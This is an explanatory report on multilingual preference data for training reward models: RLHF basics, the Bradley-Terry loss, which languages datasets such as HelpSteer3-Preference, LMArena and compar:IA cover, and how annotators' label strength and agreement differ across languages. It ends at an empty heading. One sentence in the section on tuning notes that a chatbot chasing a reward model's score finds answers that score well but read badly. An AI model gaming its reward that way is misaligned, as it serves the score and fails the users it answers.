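# Multilingual preference data for reward models: language coverage, response length across scripts, and judging answers across languages

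## What preference data and reward models are

A reward model is a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a number rating how good the answer is. Developers use reward models to tune chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Most reward models are large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) with the last layer changed to output a number instead of a word.

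Reward models learn from preference pairs. A preference pair is a prompt (the user's question or instruction) with two answers, one of which a labeller has marked as better. The better answer is called "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a model can learn from a pair even when both answers are wrong, provided the label is sound.

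The textbook's title is also the name of the whole procedure, usually shortened to RLHF. It exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, while most people can tell which of two answers is better, and find that easier than writing a good one themselves. Lambert describes three steps:

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. They collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them.
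3. They tune the language model with reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), using the reward model's scores as the reward.

RLHF became widely known when ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022. As of 2026, it is one part of a longer tuning process that also includes training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference data is still used where no automatic check exists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all matter but a program can't verify any of them.

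### One pair, from prompt to label

HelpSteer3-Preference is an open dataset of about 40,000 preference pairs from the chip maker NVIDIA, and its procedure is a good one to follow step by step. Suppose a Spanish speaker has asked a chatbot how to get limescale out of a kettle. (The question is invented, the procedure is real.)

The prompt comes from real conversations. For languages other than English, Wang and colleagues used ShareGPT, a set of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered. They then had two different language models from a pool of 17 answer each prompt. Both answers might recommend vinegar, but one might explain how long to leave it while the other omits rinsing.

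Three to five people then independently compared the two answers. They could search the web but could not use a language model. Each gave a whole number from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), excluding zero, and justified it in one or two sentences. Any one of them could also declare both answers invalid, which removed the pair from the dataset.

Suppose four annotators rated the pair of kettle answers −2, −2, −1 and +2. Wang and colleagues averaged the three votes that agreed most. Here that leaves out the +2 and gives −1.67, which rounds to −2, so the first answer is the chosen one. If those three votes had differed by more than two points, the researchers would have discarded the pair as too subjective or too carelessly read. They kept pairs that averaged zero in the published data but did not train the reward model on them.

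Other projects collect preference data differently. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, OpenAI had labellers rank between four and nine answers per prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Some datasets use no human labellers. For example, GPT-4 produced the labels for UltraFeedback, a widely used English dataset from 2023.

### Training the reward model

Labels say which answer won. The reward model has to produce a score for each answer separately, so training needs a rule that connects two scores to one outcome. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank sports teams and which is closely related to the Elo ratings of chess players. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B, both to the same prompt. Then

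P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

Suppose the reward model gives the first kettle answer a score of 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model predicts that the first answer would win about 69 comparisons in 100.

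Training compares such predictions with the labels. The loss, i.e. the penalty that training tries to make small, is

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

with the natural logarithm, averaged over all the pairs. A few values show how it behaves:

| Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Difference | Probability given to the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
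| 2.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 1.17 |
| 101.2 | 100.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Once the model ranks the two answers correctly, widening the gap between their scores still lowers the loss, but by less and less. If it ranks them incorrectly, the loss is high and the correction is strong. In the last row, which matters most for later sections, adding 100 to both scores changes nothing because the loss depends only on the difference between them.

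To build a reward model, developers start from an existing language model and add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer into one number. Wang and colleagues started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and made only one pass through the data because this kind of training is known to overfit with more. They used a scaled version of the loss, in which pairs with a strong preference count more than pairs with a slight one. Many projects discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was preferred.

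The Bradley-Terry model approximates people's preferences. It gives each answer one number, so if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, then A must tend to beat C. Measured preferences do not always follow this pattern. That number also combines accuracy, tone, completeness and everything else a labeller noticed. Lambert nonetheless judges that the model often works well in RLHF.

### Using the score to tune a chatbot

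Once the reward model is trained, developers no longer need the labelled pairs. They give the chatbot new prompts, score its answers with the reward model, and change the chatbot's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They repeat this many times.

There is a brake on the process. The reward model only approximates what people want, and a chatbot that chases its score without limit will find answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty that grows as the chatbot drifts from its starting point:

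objective = average reward − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's probabilities for its next words have moved from those of the original model, and β sets how heavily training penalizes that difference.

Wang and colleagues sampled four answers per prompt and tuned their model with REINFORCE Leave One Out, an algorithm that compares the reward of each answer with the average of the other three. On Arena Hard, an automatic test with 500 difficult user requests, the starting model scored 62.4. Tuning with a reward model trained on the English part of the data raised this to 87.0, and tuning with one trained on the multilingual part raised it to 69.8. The choice of preference pairs clearly affects the finished chatbot. It is harder to say how much of the gap is due to language, because the English part had about four times as many pairs and covered different subjects,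 and its tuning run was longer.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Developers can then calculate an implicit reward from the tuned model. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a multilingual test of reward models, includes DPO-tuned models alongside ordinary reward models.

### Ranking, scoring and LLM judges

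A reward model can be good at ranking two answers even if the score it gives a single answer is misleading. The usual test measures only ranking. Testers have the model score both answers in preference pairs with trusted labels, then calculate pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

When a chatbot drafts ten answers to one question and the system shows the user the best one, only the order of the scores matters. A safety filter that lets through every answer scoring above a fixed cut-off also depends on their actual values. With a cut-off at 50, both kettle answers fail in the first row of the table and both pass in the last row, although the pairwise accuracy is the same. The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because each training pair compares answers to the same prompt.

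*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) compares this to restaurant reviews. On Tabelog, a Japanese site, 3.5 stars often marks an excellent restaurant, while 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary. Two restaurants could rank in the same order on both sites even if their scores differed greatly from one site to the other.

The main alternative to a trained reward model is an LLM judge, a general language model given instructions on how to choose between two answers or rate one, typically from 1 to 5. One well-known prompt contains instructions to write a short comparison, give a verdict of A, B or a tie, and disregard the order and length of the answers, though the model may not manage to disregard them.

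In practice, reward models and judges differ mainly in how much computation they need. A reward model uses about as much computation to score an answer as a language model uses to produce a single token (the unit of text it reads and writes), while a judge may write hundreds of tokens before its verdict. Wang and colleagues put the difference at more than a hundredfold for models of similar size. Reward models therefore remain attractive for tuning, which requires scoring a huge number of answers.

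Some models are hybrids that write a critique before giving a score. Wang and colleagues trained such models on the same preference data, and the best of them beat their best ordinary reward models by one to two percentage points on two English-language benchmarks. Training a hybrid on the full dataset took 3,264 hours on a machine with eight high-end chips, compared with 30 hours for the ordinary reward model. All of these models, trained or prompted, can be called "evaluators".

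### Where language comes in

Nothing in the formulas mentions language. It enters through the material, and three terms help to describe how.

A script is a writing system, such as Latin, Cyrillic, Han characters, Hangul or Devanagari. One script can serve many languages.

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. Most languages need more tokens than English to say the same thing, and this surplus is called the tokenisation premium.

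A language's resource level is the amount of text in that language available for training models. Researchers seldom know what text a given model was trained on, so they estimate the level. Zhou and colleagues use each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web.

Language can then affect a reward model at five points:

- The prompts. A dataset built from chatbot logs contains the languages of the people who used that chatbot and shared their conversations. The alternative is translation: Gureja and colleagues ran an existing English test set through Google Translate, then had people check the results and removed prompts that translated badly or made sense only in English.
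- The models that write the answers. A model may be fluent in French and clumsy in Indonesian, or may reply in the wrong language altogether. Wang and colleagues told their annotators to mark such replies down.
- The annotators. They have to be fluent in the language, which often means a different workforce. One company supplied the labels for the English part of HelpSteer3-Preference and another company those for the multilingual part, so a difference between the two may come from the languages or from the companies.
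- The tokeniser. Reward models have a limit on the length of text they take in during training, 4,096 tokens in this case. A language that needs more tokens per sentence reaches the limit with less said.
- The score. The same content can get a higher or lower number in one language than in another, a shift known here as the language offset.

Gureja and colleagues observe that developers train and test reward models mainly in English. This leaves three questions about other languages. Which languages do the preference pairs cover, and how were the pairs labelled? How does answer length affect labels and scores, when length itself depends on the script and the tokeniser? And does a judgment made in one language hold in another, or between two answers in different languages?

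## Which languages preference datasets contain

Few preference datasets have a quota for each language. The mix of languages depends on where the builders get prompts and who compares the answers. Chatbot logs reflect who used the chatbot, and a public call for volunteers attracts people who speak the languages it was published in. Builders who hire people in chosen countries have more control over the mix, but they cover few languages because each one adds to the cost.

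The sizes of these datasets are hard to compare. Some projects count messages, some count votes and some count preference pairs.

### Volunteers

OpenAssistant, an open-source project, asked the public to write an entire dataset, and more than 13,500 volunteers took part. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a web app in which some volunteers wrote prompts, others wrote competing replies, and others ranked the replies.

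The dataset has 161,443 messages in 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English share to the project's origins in the English-speaking open-source community, and the Spanish share to publicity from prominent people in Spanish-language machine learning. The number of Spanish speakers had little to do with it, and Indonesian might have come second if a well-known Indonesian researcher had promoted the project instead.

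The figure of 35 languages also overstates the coverage. Of the 66,497 conversations that volunteers started, 52,159 contained only an opening prompt, with no replies to compare. A few very active users contributed a significant part of the data. In a language with few volunteers, one or two people could have decided most of the rankings.

When Wang and colleagues reviewed general-purpose preference datasets in 2025, OpenAssistant was the only multilingual one they found apart from their own.

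### Chatbot logs

Wang and colleagues took the non-English prompts for HelpSteer3-Preference from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations volunteered by users, and sampled them so that each language's share reflects how common it is in ShareGPT. The multilingual part covers 13 languages and contains 8,063 of the dataset's 40,476 pairs (19.9%). The pair counts below are approximate because they are the published shares multiplied by 8,063.

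| Language | Share of multilingual part | Pairs (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 30.2% | 2,435 |
| Korean | 10.4% | 839 |
| French | 10.1% | 814 |
| Spanish | 10.1% | 814 |
| Japanese | 7.0% | 564 |
| German | 6.2% | 500 |
| Russian | 6.0% | 484 |
| Portuguese | 5.6% | 452 |
| Italian | 5.2% | 419 |
| Vietnamese | 2.4% | 194 |
| Dutch | 2.4% | 194 |
| Polish | 2.2% | 177 |
| Indonesian | 2.1% | 169 |

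There are about 14 Chinese pairs for every Indonesian one. The Chinese total covers both Simplified Chinese, the standard in mainland China, and Traditional Chinese, the standard in Taiwan and Hong Kong, which Wang and colleagues did not separate.

Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Russian, the only languages in the table that do not use the Latin script, together make up 53.6% of the multilingual part. Comparing the English part of this dataset with the multilingual part therefore also means comparing Latin script with a mixture of scripts that is more than half non-Latin. These four languages account for only about 11% of the pairs in the whole dataset.

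The ranking of languages reflects who used ChatGPT in its first months and chose to share their conversations. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) reports that a detection tool found 45 languages in ShareGPT. English made up over 70% and Simplified Chinese about 6%, followed by Korean, French and Spanish. The top four non-English languages in HelpSteer3-Preference are the same, in the same order.

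Chinese ranks second, which is surprising because ChatGPT was not directly available in mainland China. The paper offers two possible explanations: Chinese speakers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and mainland users who got around the restriction with virtual private networks. Either way, the largest language in the multilingual part is there because of an unusual group of Chinese speakers, whose questions may differ from those of Chinese speakers in general. About thirty of the languages in ShareGPT have no pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference.

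### Public voting sites

An arena is a website where anyone can type a question in any language, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The same person supplies both the prompt and the label.

The best-known preference dataset comes from Chatbot Arena, a site later renamed LMArena and now called Arena. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site had collected about 240,000 votes by January 2024. English made up 77% of the data, Chinese 5%, and every other language less than 2%. LMArena later released about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* puts English at slightly more than half of the recent data. *mR3* (2025), which describes a multilingual evaluator trained partly on this release, reports 126 languages, with English at 52%, Polish at 10%, Russian at 7% and Chinese at 5%.

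Polish thus went from under 2% to 10% in about a year and a half. Neither source explains why. The 10% share of the release is around 14,000 Polish conversations. Some don't give a usable pair, because voters can also declare a tie or reject both answers, but the release still has far more Polish data than HelpSteer3-Preference, which has 177 Polish pairs.

*Search Arena* (2025) reports on a related site that tested models that search the web before answering. The site's 11,650 users came from 136 countries and wrote prompts in 71 languages, led by English (56.4%), Russian (11.4%) and Chinese (6.8%). More users came from Germany than from China, but German is not among the top three languages, so some users in Germany presumably wrote in English or Russian.

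These public releases are a small part of what the companies hold. In June 2026 Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes, so the release of 140,000 conversations is less than 0.2% of that number.

#### compar:IA

The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, to collect French data. It opened to the public in October 2024. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) report in *compar:IA* that it had collected over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. In their language count, 89.1% of the prompts are in French, 8.6% in English and 0.6% in Spanish.

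Visitors to compar:IA need no account and are not paid. Many come through schools and universities. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. The topics reflect this recruitment, with science, technology and education making up about 32% of them. There are also more prompts in Latin (259) than in Portuguese (234), and the Latin ones may be homework. Few prompts concern work, because users know that the government may publish whatever they type.

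A newer release, from July 2026, contains 641,277 conversation turns. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) extracted the 137,293 French conversations in which the user had picked a winner, about 17 times the number of multilingual pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference.

However, fewer French preference pairs are available for training reward models than the number of votes suggests. The government publishes the data under an open licence, but answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones may be used only for analysis and evaluation. In February 2026, 29 of the 104 models on the site were proprietary.

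compar:IA is expanding, with Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark as its pilot countries. Termignon and colleagues aim to collect tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. Danish had 1,240 prompts in February 2026. If the plan works, languages with a few million speakers could soon have more open preference data than Hindi or Arabic.

### People hired in chosen countries

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi and the rest in English. The 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They were hired through a data-labelling platform and paid $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education.

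That makes about 154,000 non-English comparisons. In each one, the annotator chose the best of four answers, so each comparison can yield three preference pairs by pairing the chosen answer with each of the others.

Zhang and colleagues wrote some of the prompts in advance so that many people would judge the same answers, and at least ten annotators responded to each of 2,582 prompts. The annotators wrote the rest, including every follow-up question. Each country also has a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, and chatbot logs and arenas have nothing comparable.

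Even well-chosen annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, Zhang and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within every country on two scales from survey research, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from concern for security to concern for self-expression. They then put the same questions to 21 language models. The models' English answers clustered at the secular, self-expressive end and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In Hindi, some models moved towards the traditional end. The language of the prompt can therefore change which answers annotators get to choose from.

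Community Alignment instructed a model to write several answers at once that reflect different values. These answers vary more than a chatbot's usual output, which makes them useful for learning where people disagree but less representative of everyday chatbot answers.

### Covering a country is not covering a language

Some datasets that look international are in English, and PRISM is the clearest case. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models about topics of their choice, including their values and controversial issues. To reach beyond Europe and North America, they ran separate studies for 33 countries. But they recruited only English speakers, and Zhang and colleagues put the non-English share of PRISM at 1%. Researchers can use PRISM to help compare what people from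 Mexico and Britain want from a chatbot, but not to test whether a reward model recognises a good answer in Spanish.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, July 2026) contains about 500,000 preference pairs, created without asking anyone to compare answers. It draws on 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in an international survey of values. A language model received a respondent's profile and survey answers, then wrote a realistic request for advice, one reply that fits the person's values and one that does not.

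All the preference pairs in PLURAL are in English. Agarwal and colleagues kept the language fixed to isolate values, since a model can write fluent Hindi and still reflect American values. They then tested whether a classifier could identify a respondent's country from the pairs. With five countries to choose from, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so English text can evidently carry a good deal of information about national values. However, PLURAL has no Hindi text for a reward model that has to read Hindi.

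compar:IA covers French but does not properly cover any country. It has more than 300,000 users in France, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open public software. The site does not record voters' location, age or occupation, so nobody can separate the votes of people in Belgium or Senegal from those of people in Paris, or correct for it if students are overrepresented.

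Community Alignment includes India, but Hindi is its only Indian language. *Pariksha* (2024), an evaluation of 30 language models, used 90,000 human judgments in ten Indian languages. Many Indians also mix languages within a sentence, which a dataset with one language label per prompt cannot represent well. *Indic LLM-Arena*, a voting site from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, accepts such mixed prompts as well as several Indian languages, but it did not yet have enough votes for an up-to-date public leaderboard when the group described its plans.

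#### Questions about a place, in the language of the place

A dataset can contain a lot of Arabic text but very little about the Arab world. To find questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, started with Aya, a large collection of questions and answers written by native speakers. They removed general questions, such as how many hearts an octopus has, which left 1,324 of 4,909 Chinese items (27%), 600 of 3,264 Japanese items (18%) and 457 of 14,210 Arabic items (3%).

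They filled the gaps with new questions and with data from other datasets, including some English ones that they translated by hand. They asked Chinese, Arabic and Japanese speakers studying abroad to write the new questions, reasoning that people notice their own customs when they leave home. The students searched social media for phrases such as "culture shock" and wrote 646 questions based on what they found.

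The finished dataset, CARE, has 3,490 questions and about 31,700 answers, which native speakers rated from 1 to 10. The highest- and lowest-rated answers to a question form a preference pair. Training on CARE improved models' answers to cultural questions more than training on general preference datasets 3 to 17 times its size, so the subject of the questions evidently mattered more for this purpose than the number of pairs.

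Even data from native speakers includes questions about regions where their language is not local. In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) combined 4,885 training examples in 14 languages from HelpSteer3-Preference and CARE, and had a language model sort them by topic. The model's labels agreed with those of native annotators on 98% of a sample of 200. Of the examples about regional knowledge, 13.1% were in a language not local to the region, such as a question in Japanese about which Italian city has Ferragamo's flagship store.

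A labeller who is fluent in Japanese may not know the answer to such a question, but these examples may still be worth keeping. CARE deliberately includes questions about foreign cultures, and in its experiments a mixture of local and foreign questions gave better results on local culture than local questions alone. In Arabic, the average score rose from 2.98 to 3.50 out of 10.

### What is missing

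The main datasets compare as follows.

| Dataset | Languages | Size | Source of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (2023) | 35, mostly English and Spanish | 161,443 messages | Volunteers |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual part (2025) | 13, led by Chinese | 8,063 pairs | ShareGPT |
| LMArena release (2025) | 126, 52% English | About 140,000 conversations | Visitors to the site |
| compar:IA (July 2026 release) | Mostly French | 137,293 French votes with a winner | Visitors, many of them students |
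| Community Alignment (2026) | English, French, Italian, Portuguese, Hindi | 233,319 comparisons | Researchers and paid annotators |
| CARE (2025) | Chinese, Arabic, Japanese | 3,490 questions | Existing datasets and native speakers |
| PRISM (2024) | 99% English | 8,011 conversations | Paid participants |
| PLURAL (2026) | English | About 500,000 pairs | A language model, from survey answers |

HelpSteer3-Preference has no Hindi or Arabic, though each has hundreds of millions of speakers, and no Bengali, Urdu, Turkish or Swahili. Community Alignment includes Hindi, and CARE includes Arabic, but with only 644 training questions. The LMArena release covers many more languages, but its top four account for 74% of the conversations. The other 122 average about 300 conversations each, and most will have fewer because the distribution is so uneven.

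HelpSteer3-Preference also has no separate set for some combinations of language and task. Wang and colleagues divided it into general, science, coding and multilingual parts, so there is no set of coding questions in Korean or science questions in Portuguese. The multilingual part may contain some, but the published figures do not count them. The prompts also differ in age. The general and science prompts come from WildChat, a larger collection of chatbot conversations that runs to April 2024, while the multilingual prompts come from ShareGPT, which stops a year earlier. Wang and colleagues suspect that the multilingual prompts are easier because people asked less of the weaker models available then.

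A developer can fill some of the gaps by merging datasets, with Chinese from HelpSteer3-Preference, Hindi from Community Alignment and Arabic from CARE. But the kind of material then varies with the language. The Chinese prompts are requests that people typed into ChatGPT, the Hindi answers were generated to differ in values, and the Arabic questions are about culture. If a reward model trained on the mixture behaves differently in Hindi and Arabic, its developer will have trouble telling whether the language or the subject matter is responsible.

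## How people label answers in different languages

A developer can rarely hire the same annotators for two languages, such as Korean and English, and two groups may use the same scale differently, with one choosing "slightly better" where the other chooses "much better". HelpSteer3-Preference is useful for studying such differences because its English and multilingual parts use the same basic guidelines and scale but different annotators.

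### Recruitment

Wang and colleagues hired more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, through two companies, to label HelpSteer3-Preference. The data-labelling company Scale AI supplied annotators for the three English parts, General, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and Code, and the translation company Translated supplied them for the multilingual part. STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, Code annotators needed experience as software engineers, and multilingual annotators had to be fluent in the language. The General part had no such requirement.

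About 85% of the annotators for the General part lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. The largest groups for the multilingual part lived in mainland China (12.9%), South Korea (7.1%), Taiwan (6.0%), the United States (5.6%), and France, Germany and Italy (5.0% each).

### Guidelines and scale

Annotators did not go straight to the comparison. They first rated each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, wordiness and overall helpfulness, and wrote 50 to 250 words to explain the helpfulness rating. Then they chose a preference between −3 and +3, whose strength was supposed to follow the gap between the two helpfulness ratings:

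| Preference | Gap in helpfulness |
|---|---|
| Slightly better (1) | 0 to 1 point |
| Better (2) | 1 to 2 points |
| Much better (3) | 2 points or more |

The guidelines set overlapping ranges for preference strength. If an annotator's ratings of the two answers differ by one point, the annotator may report a strength of 1 or 2, and if they differ by two points, 2 or 3. Two annotators can therefore agree on the rating of each answer, follow the guidelines and still report preferences of different strength. Their choice may depend on habit or on the training their company gave them.

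The scale has no zero, so annotators could not call a pair a tie. NVIDIA had already used this rule for an earlier English dataset. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted to discourage neutral ratings and make annotators look for small differences. Among pairs whose answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases. An annotator who saw no difference was supposed to rate the shorter answer as slightly better.

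Under the newer guidelines, annotators were to ignore small grammatical errors unless the errors made the text hard to read, though they could use them to choose between two otherwise equal answers. So a correct answer in slightly clumsy Polish should beat a fluent one that gets a fact wrong. This rule matters more in some languages than in others.

### The final labels

Both HelpSteer datasets turn the votes into a label as in the kettle example. Wang and colleagues also give an example of a pair they discard, with the votes −3, −1, +2 and +3. The closest three votes, −1, +2 and +3, span four points, which exceeds the limit of two.

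Votes of −1, −1 and +1 pass this check, but their average rounds to 0, which excludes the pair from training. A final label of 0 thus means that annotators slightly disagreed about which answer was better. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of the pairs that passed the check had this label.

The four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference came out as follows.

| Part | Company | Pairs | Standard deviation of labels | Weighted kappa | Characters per justification |
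|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | 18,638 | 2.042 | 0.896 | 228 |
| STEM | Scale AI | 4,918 | 2.056 | 0.894 | 223 |
| Code | Scale AI | 8,857 | 1.923 | 0.897 | 247 |
| Multilingual | Translated | 8,063 | 1.700 | 0.857 | 144 |

The standard deviation measures how far labels typically lie from their average. The average is close to zero in all four parts, so a smaller standard deviation means milder preferences. Labels in the General, STEM and Code parts have two peaks, near −2 and +2, while the multilingual labels have a single peak near 0, so the multilingual annotators more often preferred an answer only slightly or disagreed about which was better.

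The multilingual annotators also wrote shorter justifications than the General ones. Every justification had to open with a set sentence such as "@Response 1 is slightly better than @Response 2", which uses 40 to 50 characters. That leaves roughly 100 characters for the reasons in the multilingual part and 180 in the General part. Words about correctness appear in 41.9% of the multilingual justifications and 49.4% of the General ones, and words about length in 21.7% and 31.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower multilingual rates to the shorter texts. They had asked for 10 to 50 English words, and many of the multilingual annotators were presumably writing in a second language, so a short justification is weak evidence of a hasty judgment.

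### Why the multilingual labels are milder

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give firm judgments, while Translated's annotators hedged. The other is that the multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, were easier. Two models may both answer an easy question well, so their answers differ little in quality.

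Adding HelpSteer2-Preference, whose labels also have one peak near zero and a standard deviation of 1.72, makes it possible to check both explanations.

| Data | Company | Prompts | Language | Shape of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General and STEM | Scale AI | WildChat | English | Two peaks |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | English | Two peaks |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | ShareGPT | English | One peak near 0 |
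| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | 13 languages | One peak near 0 |

Neither explanation fits every row. Scale AI's annotators gave mild labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, so the company alone does not determine how firm the labels are. The source of the prompts does not determine it either, since the Code prompts came from ShareGPT and still received firm labels. Both explanations could still be partly right. Scale AI may have changed how it trained annotators between the two projects, and the Code labels may be firm because a program that fails to run is plainly worse than one that works, however simple the request.

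The labels in the Code part look much like those in the General part, although their annotators lived in different mixes of countries. The General annotators were mostly American, British and Canadian, while only a quarter of the Code annotators lived in the United States, 19.9% in India and 15.4% in Egypt. This is also evidence against the idea that national culture alone explains how people label answers.

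HelpSteer2-Preference shows that mild labels can occur in data that is entirely English. It is unclear whether language has any effect in the multilingual part, because the company, the prompts and the language all changed together. Scale AI labelled only English pairs, and the company Translated labelled only non-English pairs. Separating the three effects would require both companies to label the same English and non-English pairs, with prompts of matched difficulty. The published figures also pool 13 languages, so they could hide differences between Korean and Italian annotators as large as those between either group and the English annotators.

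### What filtering does to agreement

Weighted kappa measures how well annotators agree, compared with how well they would agree by chance. In the version used for both HelpSteer datasets,

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between annotators) / (average squared gap expected by chance).

The gap expected by chance is the gap between labels from unrelated pairs. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Squaring the gap makes large disagreements count heavily. Votes of −1 and +1 differ by 2 points and contribute 4, while votes of −3 and +3 differ by 6 points and contribute 36.

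All four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference have a kappa above 0.85, which statisticians regard as strong agreement. However, Wang and colleagues calculated these figures after filtering, which removes disagreements that kappa measures. The four votes on the kettle answers were −2, −2, −1 and +2. Removing the +2 reduces the average squared gap between pairs of annotators from 7.2 to 0.7.

Dropping pairs with strong disagreement also raises kappa. Three votes within two points of each other have an average squared gap of at most 2.7. If the labels are as spread out as in the General part, the squared gap expected by chance is about 8.3 (twice the variance). Kappa after filtering therefore can't fall below about 0.68, even if the annotators were careless.

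Wang and colleagues published the figures for each stage of HelpSteer2-Preference:

| Stage | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 |
| Three closest votes, strong disagreements dropped | 0.843 |
| Pairs with a final label of 0 also dropped | 0.878 |

The filter is a reasonable way to clean training data, since a reward model can learn little from pairs that people cannot agree on. But 0.878 describes only the labels that remained after filtering, so 0.489 is closer to how often two people hired for this work agree. The kappa of the raw votes and the share of pairs discarded in each language would be more informative for comparing languages than the filtered figure.

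A rough calculation suggests that the multilingual part has a lower kappa than the General part (0.857 against 0.896) mainly because its labels are milder, and that after filtering, annotators disagreed by about the same amount in both parts. Milder labels are closer together, which makes chance agreement more likely. The multilingual labels have a standard deviation of 1.700, so the squared gap expected by chance is only about 5.8. The two kappas then imply an average squared gap between annotators of about 0.83 in the multilingual part and 0.87 in the General part. These figures are approximate because they use the spread of the final labels in place of the spread of individual votes.

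### How mild labels reduce a language's influence

Mild labels matter for training only if the loss takes the strength of the preference into account. The one that Wang and colleagues used does. It was introduced with HelpSteer2-Preference and is called scaled Bradley-Terry:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Apart from m, it is the ordinary loss. A pair with m = 3 has the same effect as three copies of the pair with m = 1, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a kind of repeated sampling.

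An older alternative subtracts the strength, m, inside the sigmoid, as log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), which pushes the reward model to separate the two scores by at least m. The scaled version only makes the correction larger, without setting a target gap. On RewardBench, a widely used English test of reward models, a model trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7%, compared with 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and the older alternative.

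Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs in each of two languages. The invented numbers below give standard deviations of about 2.0 and 1.7, close to those of the General and multilingual parts.

| Final label | Firm language | Hedged language |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (not used) | 100 | 200 |
| 1 or −1 | 250 | 350 |
| 2 or −2 | 400 | 300 |
| 3 or −3 | 250 | 150 |
| Pairs used in training | 900 | 800 |
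| Total weight | 1,800 | 1,400 |

The hedged language supplies half of the pairs collected but only 47% of the pairs used, because more of its labels are 0. Its remaining labels are milder, so it accounts for 44% of the total weight. If the labels in HelpSteer3-Preference followed these two patterns, the multilingual part would make up 20% of the pairs but only about 16% of the weight.

A pair's influence on training depends on both its weight, m, and how far the reward model already agrees with the label. The correction to the difference between the two scores is m × (1 − sigmoid(difference)). A "slightly better" pair whose answers have equal scores gets a correction of 0.5, while a "much better" pair that the model already scores two points apart gets 0.36. Pairs with firm preferences tend to be easy, so the model learns them early and their extra influence shrinks as training goes on.

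The lower weight is appropriate if the labels are mild because the two answers really are close in quality. But if Korean annotators say "slightly better" where American ones would say "better" about an equally large difference, the reward model learns less from the Korean data than it should. This matters when languages are trained together. In a model trained on a single language, halving every weight changes little because the pairs keep their relative importance. A developer who suspects that the mild labels come from habit could use the ordinary loss or rescale the strengths within each language, but either would also discard real differences in quality.

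### Ties in seven languages

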